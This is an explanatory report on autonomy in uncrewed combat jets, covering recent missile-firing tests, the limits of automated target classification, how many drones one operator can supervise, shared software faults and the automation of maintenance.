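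Australia carried out the best-documented shot on 8 December 2025, when an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet built by Boeing, fired an AIM-120 missile over the Woomera range in South Australia. The target was a Phoenix, an Australian-made jet-powered drone, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). Boeing (2025) describes how the work was divided. After the MQ-28 took off, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar and command aircraft, took charge of it. The crew of an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter flying with the MQ-28 identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received the E-7A's permission to fire, and destroyed the drone.

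People identified the target and authorised the shot in this test, which Boeing calls an "autonomous weapon engagement". The test did not show that the MQ-28 could find a target with its own sensors or tell friend from enemy. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* points out that photographs from the trial show no infrared sensor in the jet's nose. The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* suggests that the aircraft may not have had a radar either.

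About ten days before the Australian shot, Turkey's Kizilelma, made by Baykar, hit a jet-powered target drone off Sinop on the Black Sea with a Turkish missile called the Gökdoğan. (TWZ dates the shot to 28 November 2025, and Yaylali, in *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile*, to 29 November.) Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) says the Kizilelma's own radar detected and tracked the target. If so, the Turkish jet carried out more of the engagement itself than the Australian one did.

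Baykar does not say who authorised the shot. Five F-16s took part in the test, and TWZ notes that they could have supplied the targeting data. The drone's controller could have been in one of them or on the ground, according to TWZ. The Strategist says someone aboard an F-16 most likely gave permission, since Baykar and the air force would have wanted tight control over a first attempt. That guess is sensible but unconfirmed. The test also did not address target identification, because everyone involved knew which aircraft was the target.

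In November 2026, the American YFQ-42A fired a live AIM-120 missile from a base at China Lake, California, at a target that existed only as data (D'Urso, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, 2026). The advance was mechanical, because no jet of this kind had fired from an internal bay before. Without a physical target, the test could not show that the aircraft's sensors would find one or that the missile would hit it. The YFQ-44A's shot in July, for which the Air Force used an inert missile, could not show this either (Air Force Times, *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, 2026).

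The Air Force has not said who authorised the YFQ-42A's shot. It was presumably a human operator, because the service reserves that decision to people throughout the CCA programme. It is less clear how long it will do so. In July the Air Force called human oversight a "foundational principle" of the programme and gave no end date. Earlier in the year, officials had promised only that people would keep weapons-release authority through developmental testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*.

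*YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Anduril's Mark Shushnar as saying that the July shot was "more than a simple weapons release test", but by the same account the jet still fired "as instructed". The Air Force, quoted by Rogoway, said one purpose of the YFQ-42A's earlier flights with inert missiles was "ensuring operator commands were executed precisely by the platform". An air force needs to know that its jets obey commands, but it could test this for years without learning whether the software can be trusted to choose a target.

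A test of whether software can decide when to fire would have to include something the jet should not shoot at, such as an aircraft flying an airliner's route or a friendly jet with a dead transponder. No public account of these shots describes such a test. Both CCA designs are due to fly in an exercise called Emerald Flag this month, but *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (DefenseScoop, 2026) quotes an Air Force spokesperson as saying that the service will release only "limited details" afterwards.

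### Three kinds of delegation

When people talk about letting software fire, they may mean any of three quite different things.

The most modest form of delegation is homing, in which a person picks a particular aircraft, ship or building and software guides the weapon to it. Armed forces have delegated this for decades, and the MQ-28's shot is an example. The weapon can still hit the wrong thing, but a person has considered that specific target at that time and decided to attack it.

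A commander can also delegate by class and area, for example by ordering a weapon to attack any enemy radar inside a box on the map for the next two hours. Israel's Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft that carries an explosive charge, works roughly like this. It circles over an area, listens for radar signals of a chosen type and dives on the source. The Phalanx gun on American warships can shoot at incoming missiles without human approval for each one. Drone Wars' *Meaning-less Human Control* catalogues automated features of this sort in air defence systems. A weapon that picks its own target from a class is an *autonomous weapon system*, meaning that once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

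Navies accept approving a class of target in advance for missile defence because a missile at 1,000 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 20 seconds, and very little else near a warship flies like that. The main objection to this kind of delegation is that the commander's knowledge goes out of date. A person who approves attacks on all radars in an area has not seen each radar, and an hour later one of them may be beside a hospital.

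The most ambitious form would be to let software choose whom to attack without a human specifying a class of target. None of the missile tests came close to this. The software would have to infer from behaviour who is hostile, and perhaps also which attacks would help win the war. For example, it might detect trucks driving towards the front at night and conclude that the drivers are soldiers and the trucks are worth a missile. Better sensors would be of limited help, because these judgements depend on the drivers' intentions and on what the war is for.

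The Air Force's promise that a CCA can run the firing sequence within "pilot-defined parameters" could describe either homing or delegation by class. The pilot has chosen the target if the parameters are one track and a time limit, but the software chooses it if they are a block of airspace and the words "enemy fighters". The aircraft could be the same in both cases and the firing software nearly the same, so an air force could move from homing to delegation by class by widening what pilots may enter, without buying anything new.

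### Air targets and ground targets

Delegation by class is easier to justify in the air than over land. The sky holds few objects, and nearly all of them are machines. Air forces can recognize most types of military aircraft by their speed, size and radar. Civil flights mostly follow published routes and broadcast their identity. Civilians are also less likely to stray into an air battle than into a ground battle.

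On the ground, the same pickup truck may carry soldiers in the morning and a family in the afternoon. Software would also have to recognise from the air, perhaps through smoke, when soldiers are surrendering or wounded. Even when the target is certainly military, the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, so identifying a tank correctly every time is not enough to decide whether to fire. A program trained to find barracks may not distinguish an empty one from one with a school next door.

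The comparison does not always favour air combat, though. Some ground targets never move, so planners can study a bridge or a runway for weeks and give the weapon its coordinates. Aircraft beyond visual range appear only as tracks, which a crew may have a minute to judge. A single mistake in the air can also kill hundreds of people if the aircraft is an airliner. Air defence crews have mistakenly shot down airliners more than once, with people making the decision.

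Uncrewed jets have so far tested only easy kinds of ground attack. In December 2026 Boeing announced that an MQ-28 had dropped its first bomb, at Point Mugu in California. *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) reports that the jet flew itself to a suitable release point while trying to limit its exposure to simulated threats. An operator on the ground then authorised the attack. The weapon was the earlier type of Small Diameter Bomb, which steers to coordinates and does not need to recognise a target.

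A Kizilelma had gone a step further in late June 2026, using its own camera system to find and mark a target for two guided bombs, according to Quwa's *KIZILELMA Strikes with ASELSAN’s TOYGUN in First Fully Indigenous Guidance Test*. But the target was fixed and on a test range, where there were presumably no other plausible targets.

### Why an accurate classifier can be wrong a third of the time

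Suppose software labels each radar contact "hostile" or "not hostile". In this made-up example, the radar picks up 1,000 contacts, of which 20 are hostile. The software catches 95% of the hostile contacts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The software catches 19 of the 20 enemies among 1,000 contacts. It also flags 1% of the other 980, or about 10 contacts that are not hostile. If a jet fired at all of the roughly 29 flagged contacts, about one missile in three would go towards a friend or a civilian. A 1% error rate leads to this many mistakes because the other contacts outnumber the enemies 49 to 1.

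In general, the chance that a flagged contact really is hostile is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of contacts that are hostile, *s* is the share of hostile contacts that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. The table changes one thing at a time from the starting case.

| Situation, per 1,000 contacts | Hostile contacts flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
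|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 19 | 9.8 | 34% |
| Only 2 contacts are hostile | 1.9 | 10 | 84% |
| Enemies disguise themselves, so the classifier catches 60% | 12 | 9.8 | 45% |
| Deception raises wrong flags from 1% to 3% | 19 | 29.4 | 61% |
| A second, independent sensor must agree | 18 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| The second sensor repeats half of the first one's wrong flags | 18 | 4.9 | 21% |
| Closed airspace, where 900 contacts are hostile | 855 | 1 | 0.1% |

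When enemies are rare, as in a tense week before a war, most of the aircraft the software flags as hostile are harmless, even though the software is as good as before. An enemy can also evade the classifier by flying like an airliner, and in the table's example the classifier misses 8 of the 20 hostile aircraft. Or an enemy can send false signals that make harmless aircraft look dangerous, perhaps to get an airliner shot down and its opponent blamed.

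A second sensor helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table's figures are based on two equally accurate sensors and a jet that fires only when both agree. Both sensors then mistake the same harmless aircraft for an enemy in about one in 10,000 cases. However, the pair misses about two enemies for every one that a single sensor misses, which is a serious problem for a pilot about to meet them.

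The benefit shrinks quickly when the sensors share their errors. A radar and an infrared camera measure different things, so the same flaw is less likely to fool both, but two programs that treat a silent transponder as suspicious will both misjudge a harmless aircraft whose transponder is off. Data links make shared errors easy to overlook. In the Australian test, three aircraft held the same targeting data, but the identification came from the Super Hornet, so their displays showed one observation rather than three independent confirmations.

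The last row of the table is the best argument for letting software fire at a class of targets. If civil flights have stopped and friendly jets are staying out, almost everything in the area is hostile, and the original classifier is wrong about once in 850 flags. A commander could then make delegation safe by choosing where and when to allow it, without waiting for better software. But this assumes the airspace really is closed. A damaged friendly jet might take a shortcut home through it, or an airline might miss the warning. Somebody would also have to notice when civil or friendly aircraft returned and withdraw the permission in time, which may be impossible if the jets using the software have lost their data link.

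The figures also support human approval less than they may seem to. A person who has to confirm each of the 29 flags will catch the 10 wrong ones only if they have information the classifier lacked or weigh the same information better.

### Why the software is hard to test

A test team could measure the classifier's two error rates by running it on thousands of known contacts and counting its mistakes. By the same arithmetic as for the X-62A's intercepts, an air force would need about 30,000 harmless contacts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the software wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000. At 1,000 contacts a day, the software could still wrongly flag one about every ten days.

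A radar near a busy airport could record thirty thousand ordinary contacts in a few weeks, but nearly all would be airliners on their routes with working transponders, which are the easy cases. The dangerous cases are rare, such as an airliner that has lost electrical power, a friendly fighter coming home damaged and without a radio, or an enemy pilot trying to defect. A test range can stage a few dozen of these. Simulation can produce millions, but only of the kinds that somebody thought of. Data on hostile aircraft also has gaps, because an air force will have plenty of recordings of its own jets but few of an enemy's newest fighter with its wartime settings.

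Statistics of this kind are also reliable only if future conditions resemble the test. The weather more or less will, but an enemy will look for whatever the classifier handles worst and do it deliberately. An error rate averaged over a test set may therefore be a poor guide to the first week of a war, and the enemy may save its best deception for that week. Human pilots can be fooled too, but they differ from one another, and some will be suspicious when others are not. If 500 jets carry the same classifier, a trick that works on one will probably work on all 500 until somebody changes the software.

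A major advantage of software is that engineers can correct a mistake in every jet within days, but the existing evidence comes from tests of the old version. Retraining a neural network to recognise a new decoy changes numbers throughout the network, so it may start to get contacts wrong that it used to get right. Engineers can catch many of these errors by replaying the 30,000 recorded contacts through the new version overnight. Flight tests take longer to repeat, and there are no recordings of how the enemy will respond to the change.

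One compromise is to freeze the part of the software that identifies targets and allow frequent updates to the rest. Another is to let engineers add entries to a list of known threats without retraining anything. Both keep test results valid for longer but give up some of the speed that made the software attractive. Officials who review autonomous weapons for the Pentagon have to decide how large a change requires new tests. If an enemy alters its jamming on a Monday, the air force can fly on Tuesday with a tested version that the enemy now knows how to fool, or with a new one that has had only a night of testing on replays.

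## Can a squadron run without human direction?

No air force has announced that it let software run a squadron, even for one exercise. Software can keep several jets in formation and carry out a pilot's orders, but people still choose the missions, decide which aircraft to risk and call off attacks. Air forces are working towards a smaller change, in which one person directs several aircraft. The number of aircraft one person can direct will largely determine how many people a squadron of uncrewed jets needs.

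### Decisions above the single flight

Suppose headquarters asks a squadron of twelve jets to escort bombers tonight. Three jets are due for inspection, bad weather is coming and a neighbouring unit wants the same tankers. The commander can accept the mission, bargain for an easier one or refuse. Software could estimate the odds for each option. But the right choice also depends on how badly headquarters needs those bombers to get through and what it will ask for tomorrow.

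Matching weapons to targets is easier to automate, because it is a mathematical problem once somebody has put a value on each target. Say the squadron has four missiles, each with a 50% chance of hitting, and two enemy bombers are approaching. If it fires *a* missiles at the first bomber and *b* at the second, the value it can expect to leave flying is

*V*₁ × 0.5ᵃ + *V*₂ × 0.5ᵇ

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the values of the two bombers. If the first is worth 10 and the second 4, the best split is three missiles and one, which leaves 3.25. If the second is worth 6, the best split is two and two, which leaves 4. A computer solves either version instantly. Somebody still has to say whether the second bomber is worth 4 or 6, which depends on where it is going and what is there, and whether to keep a missile for the next raid.

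Choosing which aircraft to risk raises the same difficulty. A commander might send two uncrewed jets ahead of an F-22 to draw fire. Software can estimate how many jets the squadron would lose and how much safer the F-22's pilot would be, but how many jets are worth losing for that extra safety is a policy decision.

A jet can turn for home by itself when its fuel runs low, but calling off the whole mission usually requires noticing that an assumption behind the plan is wrong. For example, the bombers may have turned back, or the "enemy" convoy may turn out to be refugees.

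In the table, "assisted" means software does part of the work and a person decides, and "untouched" means nobody has publicly tested letting software make the decision.

| Squadron decision | Standing in December 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep jets in formation and plan their routes | Automated in test flights | Set the task and the limits |
| Match aircraft and weapons to targets | Assisted | Value the targets and decide how much to hold back |
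| Re-plan during a mission | Assisted | Choose the new task, which software then carries out |
| Fit in with other forces | Assisted, through shared radar tracks | Agree on timings, airspace and tankers |
| Accept or refuse a mission | Untouched | All of it |
| Choose which aircraft to risk | Untouched | All of it |
| Stop the whole mission | Untouched | All of it |

The tasks at the top of the table have been the easier ones to automate for some time. The War Zone's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* reports that Jobe said at the Air Force's 2022 briefing that software could already do "a lot of mission planning type of activities", though he did not suggest that it could choose the mission.

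### From one drone to four

An F-22 pilot first commanded a combat drone on 21 October 2025, over a test range in Nevada. The pilot used a tablet to give orders to an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics design, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). The two aircraft types flew another exercise together in February 2026. Such teaming aims to let pilots delegate tactical tasks while keeping command, according to Military Times (2026).

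*F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) notes that crewed fighters flew beside both CCA designs in the summer of 2026 but did not control them. Then, in early October, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A using what the Air Force called high-level directives. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that software aboard the drone interpreted the directives and carried them out in real time, through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

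The pilot had authority over the drone, and the software determined how to carry out the pilot's orders. The test team had presumably made the squadron-level decisions, such as which mission to fly and with what, before takeoff. Judging whether the same pilot could direct five drones would require knowing how long the pilot could leave the drone alone and how long each order took, but public accounts of the flight give neither figure.

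Software has also begun to coordinate several CCAs. In November, Stassis reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026) that Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown them in formation and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range. Group tactics at that distance have therefore been tried in real aircraft. But carrying out a tactic is much easier than beating an opponent with it, and DARPA's AIR programme has also yet to reach fights between groups of aircraft.

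The next test, an exercise called Emerald Flag, is under way in Florida. On 3 December 2026 the Air Force confirmed that CCAs had left Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to take part. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that flight trackers recorded two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flying the roughly 1,785 miles to Tyndall Air Force Base. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls the exercise the largest evaluation of the jets so far.

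The four drones are due to join older and newer crewed fighters in an offensive counter-air mission, which means attacking the enemy's air force instead of waiting for it to attack. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who directs operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, said in September that this would be the first live run of the CCA's whole chain of tasks. He expected it to be small, with some checks as basic as "Does the button I push to say ‘target’ work properly?"

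The Air Force has published no findings yet, and it has not said who will command the drones or how many each person will direct, although its policy for the programme leaves weapon release to people. Even flying the uncrewed jets across the country took a lot of human direction. The Air Force needed clearances for the journey, and Trevithick and Altman are sure that crewed aircraft went along to watch the jets.

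### How many jets can one person direct?

Proposals have ranged from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter, but it is not entirely clear how many the Air Force now plans for (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*).

Researchers who study teams of robots have a simple formula for the upper limit. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) traces it to work by Olsen and Goodrich in 2003. They called the limit *fan-out*:

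*N* = 1 + *NT*/*IT*

Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a person can leave an aircraft alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person then needs to restore it. If a jet can be left alone for 120 seconds and each intervention takes 30, the person can attend to four other jets in that time, so *N* is 5.

The formula assumes that the jets take turns perfectly. In practice two of them will sometimes need help at the same moment, and one will have to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time, *WT*:

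*N* = 1 + *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*)

Thirty seconds of queueing per intervention cuts the answer from 5 to 3.

Cummings and Mitchell also counted the time an aircraft waits because its operator hasn't noticed that it needs help, which can range from seconds to minutes. In their simulation, one operator supervised four drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones started with a complete plan, and the operator watched for trouble, changed routes and sometimes armed and fired the weapons by hand. Waiting reduced the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of what was happening. Even in a highly automated version, where operators stepped in only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

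The table uses a standard queueing model to show roughly how quickly things get worse. The model keeps the averages of 120 and 30 seconds but lets both times vary randomly, and it assumes the person deals with one jet at a time.

| Jets per person | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 14 seconds |
| 4 | 69% | 24 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 37 seconds |
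| 8 | 97% | 98 seconds |

Two aircraft closing at 600 metres a second cover about 8 kilometres in 14 seconds and 59 kilometres in 98. A jet that needs a decision in the middle of a fight might survive a 14-second delay, but often it would not survive a 98-second one. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, a person would exceed that level with more than four jets. To keep someone with eight jets below it, each jet would have to go nearly five minutes between interventions. This example also assumes the person has no other work, whereas an F-22 pilot directing the jets would have to fly the F-22 as well.

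The averages of 120 and 30 seconds are made up, and real ones vary a lot with the task. *FleetScape* (2026) describes a system for supervising inspection drones. In trials, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and planning a new route for one took about 51 seconds. If every interruption took that long, one person could supervise roughly five drones. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a much earlier experiment in which Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search. The benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. Neither the inspection drones nor the simulated robots were under attack.

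A low average workload can also hide moments when too many aircraft need one person's help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning to handle objects such as test tubes would keep one person busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the object. But the paper warns that such averages put no limit on how many robots might call for help at the same time. This hardly matters at a laboratory bench, where a robot can pause until somebody comes. A jet cannot stop in mid-air, and it is most likely to need help during an enemy attack, when all the other jets will need it too.

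### Better tools, fewer jets or less supervision

On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a military simulation conference that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general. Turning to uncrewed aircraft, he said that if the service wasn't careful, it would "risk drowning people in the data" once it had connected everything.

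Cropsey's remedy is better tools. He compared a good interface to a phone, which is extremely complex inside but easy to use, and said the choice of what to shoot at should be "largely intuitive". Better tools shorten the interaction time in the formula, and cutting it from 30 seconds to 15 raises *N* from 5 to 9. Giving one order to a whole group helps even more, as *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* points out, because a 30-second order to four jets takes only 7.5 seconds per jet.

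Group orders stop helping when the jets need different instructions, for instance because one has a failing engine and another has lost its radar. Software that sorts the data for a simple display helps the pilot decide faster, but it has to leave things out, possibly including the evidence that an apparent enemy is an airliner. Approving four shots with a single tap is quick, but the pilot may not have looked properly at any of the targets.

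Having each person direct fewer jets is the safest option and the most expensive. If 500 CCAs all flew at once, directing them would take about 63 people at eight jets each, or 167 at three each. The Air Force could add controllers without adding fighters by putting them in the back seats of two-seat jets, aboard large radar aircraft or on the ground. Australia used a controller aboard an E-7A radar aircraft to direct the MQ-28's missile shot. But these controllers need radio links that an enemy will try to jam, and adding more of them would give up part of the saving that made uncrewed jets attractive.

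With less supervision, the jets decide more by themselves, so the neglect time grows. Cummings and Mitchell expected this to reduce the workload, but warned that people who watch automation lose track of the situation and are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. The software is most likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions, where people are also least able to help because they may not understand events well enough to tell whether it is working.

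In peacetime, the Air Force can start with one or two jets per pilot and wait for the tools to improve, which is roughly what it is doing. In a war, the pressure will probably be to supervise less, because that takes effect immediately and doesn't require better tools. This can happen without an order. A human will still officially be in the loop, but a pilot with eight jets and thirty seconds to decide will approve the suggestions on the screen.

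A pilot who trusts the jets checks them less often and can direct more of them, which is fine if they are reliable. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, has said that simulations and exercises will be key to building that trust, according to Stassis in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026). Bartlett hopes Emerald Flag will build it too. But a few trouble-free flights in an exercise could build more trust than they justify, since pilots will mostly see the jets do what the test team expected.

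### One fault, twelve aircraft

A bug in shared software can affect a whole squadron at once, just as an enemy can use one trick to fool every jet that carries the same classifier. Twelve pilots tend to make separate mistakes, and one who reads the radar correctly can warn the others.

Suppose each of twelve jets has a 2% chance of failing on a given mission. The squadron will lose an average of 0.24 jets per mission, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, it will lose four or more jets on about one mission in 14,000. If a single shared fault causes all of them, it will lose all twelve jets on one mission in 50. A commander therefore can't tell from the average alone how likely the squadron is to lose many jets at once.

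In February 2007, a group of F-22s flying from Hawaii to Japan crossed the International Date Line, and a software fault disabled their navigation and much of their communications. The pilots got back to Hawaii by following their tankers. An uncrewed jet could have done the same only if its software could follow a tanker by sight and that part of the software was still running.

Pilots can also all make the same mistake, because they share training, tactics and intelligence. A bad briefing can send all twelve to the wrong place. But some of them may realise on arrival that something is wrong, and a pilot can respond sensibly in a way that nobody planned for.

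Air forces can make their software less uniform. The CCA programme has already used mission software from more than one company. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick has flown on the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI's Hivemind has also flown CCAs. If half a squadron flew with each, a flaw in one program would leave the other half working. However, Trevithick reports that the programme is also developing a large common software library. Shared code is cheaper, and engineers can correct it everywhere at once, but a flaw in it could affect both programs. Two programs trained in the same simulator could also have the same weaknesses, even if they shared no code.

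A squadron could also delay updates on half its jets for a week, so that a faulty update would not ground them all. During that week, those jets would still have whatever weakness the delayed update was meant to fix.

A shared fault also makes all the jets need help at once, whereas fan-out estimates are based on jets needing it at different times. If eight jets request help together and each takes 30 seconds, the last one waits three and a half minutes. Human supervision, a good safeguard against a fault in one jet, is therefore a poor one against a fault in all of them, unless the supervisor can send the whole group home with one command and the faulty software still executes it.

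### Could autonomous F-16s match a piloted squadron?

A bolder claim is that autonomous F-16s could form a squadron as capable as a piloted one. It comes from Dawson's essay *AI-controlled fighter jets may be closer than we think*, published in April 2025 by The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Dawson was then a doctoral student in war studies at King's College London. The claim is Dawson's view of where the technology could go, and no squadron of autonomous F-16s existed to test it.

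No squadron runs without human direction today. The closest is the group of F-16s in Project VENOM, which still carry pilots and whose software has not yet progressed to four-against-four fights. A squadron that could not win those fights would not match a piloted one, no matter how well its jets flew.

The claim is more plausible for the years after that, and software would have a few advantages over pilots from the start. A jet without a pilot could fly again as soon as the ground crew had it ready, because nobody aboard would need sleep. An air force could also copy a proficient program into a hundred jets in a day instead of having to train each new pilot.

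Success in AIR's later stages would be good evidence that a squadron could work with software in place of its pilots, provided people still choose the missions, decide how much each target is worth and decide when to stop. There is almost no evidence either way on whether software could do those jobs as well, and Emerald Flag will not add any, because people planned it.

A fair test would give a piloted and an autonomous squadron the same missions, including some that should be refused or stopped early, and record what each squadron achieved, what it lost and whom it attacked by mistake. If both squadrons' true success rate were 80%, each would need to fly about 200 missions for the test to have a good chance of showing that the autonomous squadron is no more than ten percentage points worse. Even then, the test could miss a fault that is present in every autonomous jet but that none of the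 missions triggered.

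## Can aircraft be maintained without people?

A squadron that flew 200 missions to prove itself would need people to fuel, arm and repair its jets between flights. Software can help find a fault or estimate when a part will fail, but people still refuel the jets, load the missiles and replace parts. No air force is publicly known to have kept a combat jet flying without them. The U.S. Air Force hopes to need far fewer mechanics for its CCAs, mostly by buying simple jets and seldom flying them in peacetime. Like the smaller Reaper deployments, this would reduce the amount of work but not automate it.

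### Between landing and take-off

Most maintenance jobs between two sorties combine a decision with some manual work, and automation has gone much further with the decisions. Suppose a jet lands with a warning about the electric motor that moves one of its control surfaces. The first step is to decide whether the motor, the wiring or the sensor that raised the warning is at fault. Software can often do that by comparing what the flight computer commanded with how the motor responded. If the motor is at fault, a mechanic then opens a panel, undoes the connectors, swaps the motor and checks that the surface moves the right way.

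| Job | Decision | Handwork | Automation by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Does this dent or leak matter? | Look behind panels, feel for loose parts | Camera drones photograph parked airliners, and software marks possible damage |
| Diagnose a fault | Which part is to blame? | Connect test equipment | Computers aboard the jet run health checks |
| Refuel | How much fuel? | Attach the hose | Pumps stop by themselves, but people attach the hose |
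| Load weapons | Which weapons? | Lift, attach and arm them | People operate powered lifts |
| Replace parts | Now or later? | Remove the old part, fit and test the new one | Software forecasts some failures |
| Repair the structure | Is the damage within limits? | Cut, drill and patch | Robots do repetitive work in factories and depots |
| Release to fly | Is the jet fit? | Sign the record | Software gathers the evidence, but a person signs |

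Robots do best at repetitive work. The Air Force has used them to strip paint from F-16s with lasers, for example. In the Air & Space Forces Association's panel discussion *CCA Logistics* (2025), Mike Atwood of General Atomics described robot arms that assemble 3D-printed metal parts and said the industry had to "take the humans out of manufacturing". Maintenance is harder to automate because every part in a factory arrives new, clean and in a known position, while a mechanic may start with a bent panel and a bolt that won't turn.

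Refuelling would probably be the easiest of these jobs to give to a robot, because the fuel port is always in the same place. Loading missiles is harder, because an AIM-120 weighs about 160 kilograms, contains explosives and has to line up exactly with its launcher. Airmen did both jobs on a YFQ-44A in July 2026, according to photo captions in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026). The published accounts of CCA trials don't mention a robot doing either job.

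Startup is the ground job that a CCA comes closest to doing alone. Atwood said that an operator could press a button over a satellite link to make General Atomics' jet start its engine, taxi and take off. But in the U.S. Air Force's 2026 slides, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, maintenance personnel launch the jets, so the service evidently still wants people nearby.

### Predicting a failure

Mechanics have traditionally replaced a part after a fixed number of hours, which wastes good parts, or waited until it broke. *Predictive maintenance* uses sensor data to estimate when a part will fail, so that they can replace it just beforehand. In the simplest version, software extends a trend in a straight line:

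hours left = (safe limit − latest reading) / rise per hour

If an engine bearing's vibration has risen from 2 to 3 millimetres a second over fifty flight hours, and engineers consider 5 unsafe, the bearing has about 100 hours left at that rate. Wear often speeds up towards the end, so engineers also need records of how earlier bearings failed, and a new aircraft has few of those.

Somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept. On cost alone, it makes sense to replace a part now if

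*p* × *F* > *W*

where *p* is the chance that it fails before the next opportunity to replace it, *F* is what the failure would cost, and *W* is the value of the working life that early replacement throws away. Let *W* be $5,000. If a failure would cost $50,000 in repairs and a lost sortie, mechanics should replace the part once *p* passes 10%. If it would destroy a $30 million jet, they should do so once *p* passes about one in 6,000. Few forecasts can distinguish one in 6,000 from one in 600, which is a good reason to keep fixed replacement dates for the most critical parts.

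The American armed forces have been slow to adopt predictive maintenance. The Pentagon issued its first policy on it in 2002. In *Military Readiness* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the services were running pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts on the basis of forecasts. Army and Navy officials gave it examples of accidents with Apache helicopters and F/A-18 fighters that forecasts might have prevented. But officials acknowledged that their experience was limited, and the services mostly lacked measures that would show whether the method worked.

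Many of the obstacles were organizational and had little to do with the quality of the forecasts. Units were used to ordering a part after it broke, so the services had to start changing the rules to let them order early. Defense News' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?* (2022) adds that GAO found little enthusiasm among ordinary maintainers. The Air Force had no service-wide approach. Airforce Technology reported that it chose aircraft such as the B-1 bomber and KC-135 tanker for predictive maintenance partly because those responsible for maintaining them had argued for the change.

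GAO made 16 recommendations, and the services had carried out nine by January 2026. The Air Force put one office in charge in April 2023 and updated its plan that May. It also told GAO that it would set numerical goals by December 2025 and procedures for monitoring results by June 2026, but as of January GAO had received no update on either. The Navy has gone further and now tracks figures such as hours of maintenance per flight hour. Predictive maintenance passed the trial stage years ago but has not clearly reached routine use in the Air Force, even though Air Force policy calls for it.

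A forecast also doesn't help much if there is no spare part. *Air Force Seeks $3.2 Billion Plus-Up to Improve Aircraft Readiness* (Cox, 2026) reports that the Air Force asked Congress in April 2026 for an extra $3.2 billion for spares. Some F-22 parts take months to arrive, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Meink Orders Shift of Maintenance Effort to High-Priority Fleets amid Parts Shortages*. If a bearing has 100 flight hours left and the replacement takes six months, the jet may still be grounded until the part arrives.

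CCAs start with some maintenance advantages. Atwood wants the jet to monitor its own condition in flight so that the ground crew knows before it lands what to repair. Andrew Van Timmeren of Anduril told the same panel that the company's jet uses a type of commercial engine that has flown millions of hours, and General Atomics reuses parts from the Reaper. Engineers should therefore have failure records for many components from the first day, though they will have fewer records of how those components behave in a fast jet that spends most of its life parked.

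### Jets in storage

Fighter pilots have to fly often to stay proficient, which wears out their aircraft, but software doesn't need the practice. In July 2024 General Kenneth Wilsbach, then head of Air Combat Command, said that CCAs would sit in hangars in "flyable storage" and fly perhaps once a month, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The people who direct them would practise mostly in simulators. The Air Force has chosen Beale Air Force Base in California as the preferred home for a unit that would keep jets ready this way. DVIDS's *Department of the Air Force Begins Ground Testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft* promises a "substantially lower" number of airmen than for other aircraft but gives no figure.

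Much of that saving would disappear in a war. A hundred jets that each fly once a month make about three flights a day in total. If each flew twice a day, ground crews would have to inspect, fuel and arm a jet 200 times a day, about 60 times as often. Parked aircraft also deteriorate as seals dry out and batteries run down. Sensors that work only in flight may not detect this, so an air force could discover only when a war begins that some of its stored jets won't start.

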